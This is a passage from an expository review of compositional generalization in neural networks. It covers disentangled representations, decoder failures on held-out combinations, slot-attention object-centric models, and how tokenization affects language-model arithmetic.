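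These averages rule out the rotation. In the rotated code, an environment with larger objects would have the average (0.71a, −0.71a), which shifts both latents, but the averages given to the learner shift only one. Aragam and colleagues prove that the best-fitting decoder also produces the right distribution of outputs for the unseen average (a, a), with an error that shrinks to zero as the training data grow. With ten factors, 11 training environments are enough for all 1,024 combinations of shifts, 1,013 of them new.

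The result is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Gaussian factors can take any value, so the new combinations do occur in training, though rarely. If a is 3, about one picture in 740 from the environment with larger objects already has a hue of 3 or more. The theorem also requires the output to have exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, but images have thousands of pixels. Someone must still supply an environment for each factor, which is a form of supervision.

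### Disentangled models and held-out combinations

A disentangled code is useful for systematic generalization only if it works for new combinations of factors. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) on two image datasets. dSprites contains simple white figures that vary in shape, size, angle, and horizontal and vertical position, and 3DShapes contains coloured objects in a room. They used three kinds of test to compare ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, which penalize dependence between latents more directly than β-VAEs do.

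The easiest test divided each dSprites factor into three ranges and left out one of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The models still saw ellipses in the bottom right corner during training, for example, but not at one particular size and angle. The harder test left out every picture with a certain pair of values, such as all squares in the right half of the image. This is the closest to holding out blue triangles. The hardest test left out every picture with a shape in the right half, so the models had never seen those positions.

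Every model passed only the easiest of the three tests, regardless of its degree of disentanglement. Disentanglement did affect how the models failed. When a square appeared on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew a different shape that they had seen there.

Montero and colleagues also designed a task that requires a model to recombine what it has learned, because reconstruction doesn't. The model receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first picture with the shape of the second. The table gives the disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, and the drawing error, measured as negative log-likelihood.

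| Left out of training | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| one combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| all pictures with a certain pair of values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| a range of values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The model with the held-out pair was also the least disentangled, so this experiment alone can't show that disentanglement isn't enough. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) removed most of that doubt. Its typical models had alignment scores above 0.95 and still failed on held-out pairs in three datasets. One of these pairs closely resembled the blue triangle. The models had seen pill-shaped objects in red and orange, and other shapes in blue and purple, but no blue or purple pills. Given one, they usually got the colour right but drew a sphere. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models also got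 the shape wrong far more often than the position.

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested learned codes by training simple predictors on them with few labels. They compared disentanglement methods with emergent language, in which the code is a message made of discrete symbols. More pressure to disentangle made generalization to new combinations worse, while the emergent-language codes generalized well.

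*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar test of β-VAE codes. A small neural classifier correctly classified both the shape and the size of held-out combinations 14.75% of the time on 3DShapes, 2.34% on MPI3D (pictures of objects on a robot arm), and 0% on dSprites. A linear classifier scored 0% on all three datasets.

### Encoder or decoder

These failures could come from the encoder giving a blue pill the wrong code, or from the decoder producing the wrong image from the right code.

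The 2022 experiments by Montero and colleagues clearly implicate the encoder. It gave held-out pictures codes that were shifted towards those of familiar combinations. The same shift occurred when the team removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values. In another experiment, they trained a full model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder without some of them. The model again failed on the omitted combinations, although its decoder had learned to draw them.

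The decoder is not reliable either. In 2021 the team gave a decoder the true factor values instead of an encoder's output, and it still failed to draw the held-out pairs.

Models did correctly redraw some new combinations, including new pairings of floor and wall colour, and of object shape and background colour. Montero and colleagues' explanation is that floor and wall colour determine different pixels, so a model can learn each from its own part of the picture. By contrast, shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model must also learn how they combine.

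Other results complicate this explanation. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, models encoded and decoded unseen combinations of object size and viewing angle sensibly, although both factors affect the object's pixels. Tonnaer trained models with limited supervision about how pictures change, and found that the encoder often encoded new combinations meaningfully even when the decoder couldn't draw them. Shape may be unusually hard, or the encoder may need more guidance than pictures alone provide.

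### Drawing a bump from perfect coordinates

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the decoder on its own. The network receives x and y coordinates and must draw a small round bump at that position in a 28 by 28 image. The input is perfectly disentangled because separate neurons carry x and y. In one version, each coordinate has 28 input neurons, and those nearest the right value are active. In another, each coordinate is a single number.

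The training pictures leave out all bumps centred in a square in the middle of the image. Every x coordinate and every y coordinate still occurs in training, since there are bumps above, below and on both sides of the square. A network that used the coordinates independently would have no difficulty with bumps in the middle.

All the networks largely failed there, with every input code that Liang and colleagues tried. They drew several bumps instead of one. To explain the pattern, the team gave a network the correct code for x together with the average of all the training codes for y, and then did the reverse. The sum of the two resulting pictures closely matched what the network drew for the new position:

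picture(x, y) ≈ picture(x, average y) + picture(average x, y).

The network was thus adding up familiar pictures that shared either coordinate with the new position. The correct bump must match both.

The same thing happened when only one factor, rotation, varied. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten "4" at every angle except those between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the digit at 160° and the digit at 200°, overlaid on each other.

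### Mixing from layer to layer

Since x and y are separate at the input, the layers after it must mix them. Liang and colleagues measured this by moving each coordinate slightly and recording how a layer's activity changed. Let a be the change per unit of x and b the change per unit of y, each a list with one entry per neuron. The factorization score is

1 − |a · b| / (a · a + b · b).

If the two movements affect different neurons, a · b is 0 and the score is 1. If they have exactly the same effect, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the lowest possible value. Two changes of equal size at an angle of 60 degrees give a score of 0.75.

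In the convolutional networks, the score and the accuracy of a linear readout of x and y both fell gradually through the layers. In fully connected networks, the decline was smoother but larger. The task doesn't require this decline, because moving a round bump sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in orthogonal ways. A correctly drawn bump would therefore score 1, except near the edge of the image.

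Liang and colleagues blame the gap in the training data. The inputs form a complete square of coordinates, but the training pictures cover a square with a gap in the middle. As the layers turn coordinates into pictures, they stretch and squeeze the code, most of all around the gap. Training does not penalize this distortion because no training example lies inside the gap.

### Forcing each factor into pixel space

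Two changes made the networks draw correct bumps at new positions. Both force the networks to turn each coordinate into a separate picture before combining the pictures.

The first changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y gets its own learned 28 by 28 picture, and later layers combine the two pictures for a given position. This was not enough by itself because the learned pictures could still store details of particular training positions, so Liang and colleagues added two penalties. They write each picture as a sum of patterns, each a column profile multiplied by a row profile. One penalty favours few patterns, and the other favours profiles that vary little along their length. With both penalties, the learned pictures became vertical stripes for x and horizontal stripes for y.

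Without penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The penalty on the number of patterns helped only slightly. The penalty on variation helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the best results on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

The second change is to the training data. Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes, one for each column and one for each row, with the other coordinate set to −1 to mark it as absent. A network trained on stripes alone drew two crossing stripes when given both coordinates, even at positions in a held-out corner of the image. It learned to keep only the intersection after it was also trained on a small number of bumps from outside the corner.

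The stripes also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For an image N pixels wide, the number of examples needed to place 90% of new bumps correctly grew roughly as N³ when a network trained only on bumps. A network that also trained on stripes needed 2N stripes and about 7N bumps, or 56 stripes and about 196 bumps for N = 28. Doubling the width of the image would double both numbers, but would multiply the number of examples needed with bumps alone by about eight.

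This fix requires images that show one factor without the other. A stripe can show "x is 14" with no particular y, but there is no comparable picture of "triangle" with no particular size or position. The designer must also know the factors in advance. Liang and colleagues don't present either fix as a general solution, and they have not yet tested either one on standard disentanglement datasets.

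### Which tasks a separated input can support

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives a more general account of what a network can do with separated factors. It analyses kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and train only a final weighted sum. Very wide networks can behave almost like these models. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

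For inputs with two components, such a model always computes

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term is specific to each pair, so it allows the model to memorize any training set. For a new pair, this term is zero, so the model can only add a value for the first component to a value for the second.

If each symbol stands for a hidden number and the answer is the sum of two numbers, the correct rule already has the required form, a sum of separate contributions. Naming a figure's shape from separate colour and shape fields also qualifies, since the colour can contribute nothing.

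Transitive equivalence is a task that it doesn't support. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another. The model learns from some pairs whether their members are equivalent, and must work out the rest, for example that A matches C because both match B. Let the correct answer be 1 for equivalent items and −1 for others. If the four pairs below are all new, the additive form requires

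f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

The correct values add up to 2 on the left and −2 on the right. No f₁ and f₂ can satisfy this, so the model must get at least one of the four values wrong, whatever other pairs it trains on. It fails even though the two inputs are perfectly separated, because the answer depends on how they relate to each other.

Drawing a bump is also not additive, because a pixel should light up only if both its column and its row match. This gives a simple explanation for the superposed bumps. In a simplified case, the bump is one pixel and every pixel is a separate output. A pixel in the middle of the square is then dark in every training picture, so a kernel model that starts from zero weights leaves it dark. Pixels in the same column but outside the square do light up for some training positions with that x, so f₁ tends to light them a little, and f₂ does the same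 along the row. The resulting picture has light in the right column and the right row but none where they cross. Stripes help partly because they light up pixels inside the square. But Liang and colleagues' network with penalties drew correct bumps without any such examples, so a network that changes its internal representation can avoid this limit.

### Leaks and shortcuts

Even on additive tasks, a separated input does not guarantee correct answers. Training spreads the weights over all the available terms, so the model partly relies on f₁₂, which then contributes nothing to a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In their addition task, the training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a chosen set of p symbols. The model's answer for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

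m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. S is ½ if it encodes only single components, and m is then 1. If S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, so for 3 + 4 the model answers 4.7. With p = 3, it answers 6.0. In the linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues, the tags weakened the colour output for a held-out blue triangle in a similar way.

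Extra layers can make the leak worse. In random ReLU networks, the representation encodes whole combinations of factors more strongly as depth increases. In the limit of infinite depth, it encodes only whole combinations, so the model becomes a lookup table.

Lippl and Stachenfeld checked these predictions in convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers, whose representations could all change during training. The inputs were images placed side by side, and each image's category stood for a number to be added. The networks' answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts. Larger training sets and more space between the images both brought the answers closer to the correct sums. In the convolutional networks, more space also made the representation encode single images more strongly.

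The theory also allows tasks in which a third input, the context, determines which of two features matters, provided that each feature has appeared in each context. But in the hardest version, models could take a shortcut, because the context alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training examples. Kernel models got either all or none of the new combinations right, depending on depth and the type of nonlinearity. The deep networks did worse than chance on this version and better than chance on two easier versions, where training covered more combinations of the features. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices could explain why studies of disentangled representations have reached such different conclusions.

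## Objects as the units of an image

Another way to divide a picture is by object instead of by factor. A table with a cup, a lamp and a book on it may be a new scene even though each of the three things is familiar. A network that splits the scene and processes each object separately receives only familiar inputs, much like a network that reads SCAN commands one word at a time. With 192 kinds of object, as in one of the datasets below, such a network has to learn only those 192 kinds instead of more than a million possible sets of three.

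Unlike the words of a command, though, the objects in a picture don't arrive already separated, so the network has to find them itself.

### How slot attention finds objects

Most recent methods use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is a list of numbers meant to describe one object. The network gets no labels and learns by redrawing pictures from their slots:

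1. A convolutional network turns the picture into feature vectors xᵢ, one for each location. The vectors also record where the location is.
2. Each slot sⱼ starts at a random value, drawn from a distribution that all the slots share.
3. The network compares every location with every slot. The score is Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps with outputs of length D.
4. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares, aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), so the shares of each location add up to 1.
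5. Each slot takes a weighted mean of the locations' features, with its shares as the weights.
6. A small recurrent network updates the slot from this mean. The system goes through steps 3 to 6 three times.
7. A decoder draws each slot as a separate picture with a mask, and the masks determine how the pictures combine.

Step 4 takes the softmax over the slots, so a larger share of an input for one slot leaves less for the others. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 over the inputs instead, and two slots could both put most of their weight on the same object.

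Suppose a picture has four locations, each with one feature. The features are 2 and 1 for a light object and −1 and −2 for a dark one. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the learned maps and sets each slot to its weighted mean. For the first location, the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for A and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for B, which gives A a share of 0.69.

| Round | A's share of locations 2, 1, −1, −2 | New value of A | New value of B |
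|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0.60, 0.40, 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.72, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.87, 0.13, 0.02 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

A small random difference at the start determined which slot took which object. After three rounds, A was close to 1.5, the average of the light object's two locations.

All the slots use the same parameters. Slot attention therefore divides the input but shares the network, the reverse of Li's separate networks. Any slot can describe any object, and the designer can add slots after training. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8 on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 100 is a perfect one. A simpler network without competition between slots scored 60.4. When Locatello and colleagues raised the number of slots from seven to eleven, the masks remained good on scenes with up to ten objects.

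### New combinations within one object

The competition divides locations among the slots, so a blue triangle's colour and shape, which come from the same locations, end up in the same slot. As in Locatello's earlier theorem about codes of whole images, nothing in the training ensures that the slot represents them separately. A later network that takes the triangle's slot as input may then receive a list of numbers unlike any it received in training.

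Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested this on the images on which disentangled models had failed. Their slot attention model saw no blue or purple pills in training, yet reconstructed them almost perfectly. Its error was 9.76, compared with 180.34 for an ordinary autoencoder, and images with an error below 20 usually look identical to the original. The model could therefore reconstruct a new combination of colour and shape without a code that separates the two.

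New rotations were harder. After training without half of the rotations of a heart, the model seemed to recognize the shape and the angle but drew the heart badly. Montero and colleagues suggest that the dip of the heart at a new angle is in effect a new local feature, which the decoder has never drawn. They tested this with pentominoes, figures made of five squares, whose outlines have only straight lines and right angles. When one pentomino is missing at some angle, others still supply the same local features. A simplified model with a single slot succeeded, with an error of 2.15 on the held-out rotations compared with 10.55 for the ordinary autoencoder. It also redrew three shapes that were absent from training, with an error of 2.63.

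The codes were much less useful for naming the shapes. A classifier that read the shape from the slot was right 97.7% of the time on familiar combinations and 49.9% on held-out ones, even though the same slot held enough information to redraw the figure. A linear classifier could not solve the task even on the training data. Montero and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of nearly 48 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The model probably recombines pieces of outline instead of using a general code for shape.

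Separating the properties takes a second step. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, assume that each slot is a sum of contributions from the object's attributes,

s = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + … + b.

Changing an object's color from red to blue then moves its slot by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the object's shape. Their network measures each slot along a set of learned directions. Blocks, one for each attribute, compete for these measurements much as slots compete for locations. On three datasets, the resulting codes separated the attributes better than those of earlier methods.

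Gandhi and colleagues also prove that the blocks can be recovered up to their order and a constant shift, but only under strict conditions. For example, no attribute can have exactly as many values as there are combinations of two others, so with two sizes and four colours there can't be eight shapes. The slots must also already be correct, and the attributes must occur independently of each other. Leaving blue triangles out of the training set breaks this independence, so the theorem doesn't cover training sets with missing combinations, which matter most here.

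### Slots and patches on the same questions

Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far, in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They asked whether slots help a network answer questions about objects with new combinations of properties. They built three sets of computer-generated scenes, each with three to six objects:

- **CLEVRTex:** 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, such as a monkey's head in blue denim, for 192 combinations.
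- **Super-CLEVR:** 21 kinds of vehicle that vary in size, material, colour and texture, for 2,688 combinations.
- **MOVi-C:** 36 kinds of household object in 3 sizes, for 108 combinations.

In each world, they kept 20% of the combinations for the test, and the test scenes contain only objects with these combinations. The "easy" training set used the other 80%, "medium" used 40% and "hard" used 20%. For Super-CLEVR, they reduced these shares to 10%, 5% and 1%, because with the original shares the test was no harder than ordinary test data. Every training set had 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image, so only the number of combinations changed.

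DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, first converted each image into 256 vectors, one per patch. The object-centric version, DINOSAURv2, uses slot attention to compress these vectors into seven slots. It learns by reconstructing DINOv2's features instead of the pixels. A transformer with two or five layers then answered the questions from either the patches or the slots. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out combinations, with patches before the slash and slots after it. One baseline received only the question, and another received the true properties of every object.

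| Training set | Question only | Two layers | Five layers | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 42.0 | 69.5 / 76.5 | 85.4 / 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 41.8 | 58.8 / 71.2 | 70.3 / 73.3 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 41.4 | 50.0 / 55.6 | 55.4 / 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 45.0 | 60.9 / 60.6 | 68.1 / 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 44.9 | 57.0 / 58.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 91.6 |
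| Super-CLEVR, hard | 43.9 | 49.7 / 50.9 | 51.7 / 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 48.7 | 57.5 / 58.5 | 60.0 / 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 47.8 | 53.6 / 54.7 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 48.0 | 51.4 / 53.0 | 54.0 / 54.0 | 78.8 |

With the small answering network, slots scored higher than patches in eight of the nine rows, by as much as 12.4 points. With the large one, patches scored higher on all the easy sets and two of the medium ones, while slots and patches were nearly level on the hard sets. Results with a second encoder, SigLIP2, followed the same pattern. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better when data, variety or computing power is limited. The small network's results support this, but the large network's results on the hard sets are closer to a tie than a win for slots.

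Having fewer vectors doesn't by itself explain the slots' advantage. Accuracy with the small network on CLEVRTex medium fell by 4.8 points when the team used a trained attention layer to reduce the 256 patches to seven vectors, and by 9.1 points when they grouped the patches into seven clusters by similarity.

Slots also saved computation. On Super-CLEVR easy, the large network needed 1.5 times as much computation with patches to match the best accuracy it reached with slots. With three times as much, its accuracy with patches was 3.5 points higher. On the hard set, its accuracy with patches was still lower after three times the computation. These figures count only the answering network's computation, not the 300,000 steps used to train the slots.

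The team also varied the number of training images on MOVi-C easy, from 1,024 to the full 40,000. Slots did better than patches at every size with the small network, while patches overtook them only at 40,000 with the large one. The variety of combinations mattered more than the number of images for both, in line with Madan and colleagues' experiments.

These results do not show systematic generalization on the hard sets. On CLEVRTex hard, the large network with slots was right 90.2% of the time on familiar combinations and 55.5% on new ones. Its accuracy on new combinations was only 14 points above that of a network that never saw the image. Even with the objects' true properties, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 76.2%, so finding the objects and their properties perfectly would not have solved the problem.

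### Guarantees for the decoder and the encoder

Wiedemer's earlier drawing network received each shape's properties as input. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder can find the objects in an image itself and still handle scenes that combine whole objects in new ways.

Suppose every training picture shows two figures at similar heights, either both high or both low. The test shows one high and one low. An additive decoder draws each slot separately and adds the results,

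picture = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂),

so what it draws for the first figure can't depend on the second. If it draws a high figure correctly in training, it draws the same figure correctly next to a low one. The theorem requires training to include every possible state of each object, with no gaps in the range of scenes, and each pixel to depend on at most one object. The second requirement excludes occlusion, where one object hides part of another. The first excludes the lone blue triangle, because a blue triangle is itself a state of an object that training never showed.

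The encoder has no such guarantee. It receives the whole picture at once, and ordinary training only makes it agree with the decoder on familiar scenes. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore let the decoder produce new scenes for it. They take the slots of two training pictures, exchange some of them to get a new list z′, draw it, and encode the drawing again. The extra loss is the average of

‖encoder(decoder(z′)) − z′‖².

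In the example, this would combine the high figure from one picture with the low figure from another. The table shows the effect on a slot attention model trained on scenes with two simple figures that never overlap. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect. Every version scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

| Version | Slots match the true objects | Picture redrawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| standard slot attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
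| additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| additive decoder and extra loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| the same, with slots that start at fixed values | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone brought almost no improvement, which fits the theory, since a decoder that can draw new scenes is of little use if the encoder gives it the wrong slots. Standard slot attention isn't additive because its masks depend on all the slots together. That dependence lets it draw one object in front of another, which is necessary for real scenes but incompatible with the additivity that the guarantee requires.

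Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the encoder is the harder half in general. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, also allow limited interactions between objects. For an additive decoder f, the requirement is simple:

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0 for any two different slots k and l.

A designer can build this requirement into the decoder or penalize violations of it, even for combinations that never occurred in the training data. The corresponding requirement for an encoder applies only along the directions in which real pictures can vary. For pictures outside the training data, those directions are unknown, so a designer cannot specify the requirement in advance.

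Their experiments used computer-generated pictures of one or two animals against a background. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. All the networks scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations, and the table gives their accuracy on new ones.

| New combination | Slot attention, trained with labels | Transformer, trained with labels | Transformer, trained without labels |
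|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The two animals never overlapped, so each pixel belonged to one of them and the encoder could treat them separately. An animal and its background interact more, because the animal's outline determines which parts of the background are visible. Dividing a scene into objects worked almost perfectly for the two animals and failed almost completely for an animal and its background.

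Brady and colleagues tried two remedies that use the decoder. Replay trains the encoder on recombined slots, as in Wiedemer's extra loss. Search starts from the encoder's slots for a new picture and adjusts them until the decoder redraws the picture correctly. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Only search was available for new textures, because the slots held whole animals and exchanging them could not produce a familiar animal with a different familiar texture.

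Encoders with large-scale pretraining also did much better on both tests without either remedy. The theory therefore shows only that a decoder may reduce the amount of data needed, not that perception needs a decoder. Kapl and colleagues' encoders had such pretraining, which may explain why unseen backgrounds made hardly any difference in their MOVi-C scenes, as may the fact that their questions were only about the objects.

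### What counts as an object

All these results depend on the slots corresponding to objects. Early slot attention separated objects well when they were smooth and plainly coloured. Locatello and colleagues expected difficulty with complicated textures and backgrounds, and *ClevrTex* (2021) confirmed that almost every method of the time did far worse on CLEVR-like scenes with rich materials. A model that must reproduce pixels gains a lot from grouping similar colours, so it can split a striped ball between slots. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, still describe slot attention as too sensitive to such low-level features and weak on contours and shapes. *QASA* (2026) reports that reconstructing pretrained features, as DINOSAUR does, helps with real images.

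Choosing the number of slots is another difficulty. Kapl and colleagues used seven, enough for six objects and a background. With five slots, the large network's accuracy on CLEVRTex easy fell from 82.5% to 71.9%. With eleven, it rose to 85.7%, and patches no longer did better there. But extra slots can also split up a single object, which is why Montero and colleagues used only one slot for their pentominoes. *QASA* adapts the number of slots to each image.

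Even an ideal method would need a criterion for what counts as an object. A chair is one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or a larger number of surfaces, and the reconstruction loss doesn't favour any of these. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built two models with one level of slots for objects and another for parts. On photographs with labelled parts, the models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts, counting a part as located if a slot's region overlapped the labelled one by at least half. The part slots still gave the best slot-based accuracy on questions about real photographs, 48.6%, but DINOv2's ungrouped patches reached 49.3%. This suggests that slots lose some information needed to answer ordinary questions. It doesn't contradict Kapl and colleagues' findings, because the questions did not test held-out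 combinations.

People who prepare datasets don't agree on a definition either. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) uses the SpelkeBench benchmark, which defines an object as a region that moves together. Its makers removed kitchen sinks and traffic signs because these normally don't move, although other datasets label them as objects.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, reply that finding objects is now largely a solved problem, because segmentation models do it better than slots. These models learn from images in which masks mark the separate objects. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, the best slot method's masks scored 29.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true objects. The segmentation model HQES scored 63.8 and the better-known Segment Anything scored 69.7, although neither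 had been trained on such scenes. HQES needed only 151,000 training images, but the people who prepared the masks for those images had already decided what counts as an object.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to reduce the spurious influence of backgrounds. They cut out each object, placed it on plain grey and gave it to CLIP, a pretrained image classifier. On Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. But they used the correct label to choose which mask to classify for that result. When the system chose the mask using the confidence of several classifiers, accuracy was only 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, which gives objects the wrong backgrounds, this method scored 88.6%, below the 91.9% that CLIP scored on the uncut images. Rubinstein and colleagues regard choosing the relevant object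 as the main remaining problem.

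## Words, subwords and learned chunks as the units of text

The words of a SCAN command arrive already separated. For language models, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. The network gets only each token's number in a fixed list.

### How the cuts fall

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how it builds the list:

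1. Start with single characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, and add the joined pair to the list.
3. Repeat until the list reaches a fixed size.

The tokenizer then splits new text by making the same joins in the same order. Which pieces exist depends on frequency, so in GPT-3's vocabulary a number like 710 can have its own token while 711 does not.

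The same word can also produce different tokens. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reprints the rule Llama 3's tokenizer uses to split text into rough pieces before the joining step. A piece can include one space or punctuation mark before the word, so "jump" at the start of a text, after a space and after a bracket enters the joining step as three different strings. The network has to learn that the resulting tokens stand for the same word.

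Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. The number 580 is a single token on its own, but 12580 is split into 125 and 80, so no token corresponds to 580. *IGC* (2025), a paper about building a calculator into a language model, points out that which token contains the digit at a given position from the right depends on the number's length. In such cases each token is an invariant unit, but the word and the number are not.

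### Addition with shifted groups

Singh and Strouse tested what this does to addition in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also group digits from the left. Writing commas in the numbers forces the tokenizer to group them from the right. Their example is 8302080 + 3529456:

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| first number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
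| second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

On the right, each group in the sum depends on the groups above it and perhaps a carry. On the left, 315 combines the last digits of 830 and 352 with the first two digits of 208 and 945.

The test had 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. There are about 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers alone, so nearly every problem is a new combination of familiar tokens. With eight worked examples in the prompt, grouping digits from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well as commas. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help.

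In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when digits were grouped from the left and the sum had more digits than either number. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token of the answer begins, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

When the sum had as many digits as the longer input, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right even with digits grouped from the left. In two thirds of those problems the inputs had different lengths, so their groups did not line up. Misalignment between the inputs therefore reduced accuracy little when the answer lined up with one of them.

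Hugging Face ran a more controlled test by training models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data with different tokenizers. The problems covered all four basic arithmetic operations and included decimals. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Digits | Pure byte-pair encoding | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
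| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Single digits, the only units here that are the same in every number, had a clear advantage at three or more digits. But all these models did poorly on longer problems, so an invariant unit was far from enough.

The advantage could come from what the network reads or from what it has to write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied the two separately in small transformers that learned three-digit addition. A network that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and the training signal doesn't reward it for getting only some of them right. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each model.

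| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% |
| one token | single digits | 98.6% |
| single digits | one token | 98.9% |
| one token | one token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the results to the output format. Models with the same output format had similar training curves. Just before the answer, the models that wrote single digits had computed only the next digit, while the others had computed all three. But the final accuracies don't distinguish between the two explanations, because using single digits in either the input or the output was enough to reach about 99%.

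Both designs are still in use. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for up to three digits. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues tested eight leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they added almost perfectly. In multiplication and division, models that did little or no reasoning before answering got at most 60% of the leading digits right, and the others used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation.

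Better units alone may not fix errors in arithmetic. Baeumel's team reports in *The Lookahead Limitation* that all the models it studied had trouble adding several numbers, whatever their tokenizer or size, because they looked only one digit ahead for carries. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compared byte-pair encoding with three alternatives, including working directly on bytes. None of them combined arithmetic and ordinary language ability better than byte-pair encoding did.

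### New words from familiar parts

Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of words morphemes. The Turkish word "evlerinizden", for example, means "from your houses" and consists of "ev" (house), "-ler" (plural), "-iniz" (your) and "-den" (from). Turkish speakers can build and understand words they have never heard, so morphology is a natural test of systematic generalization.

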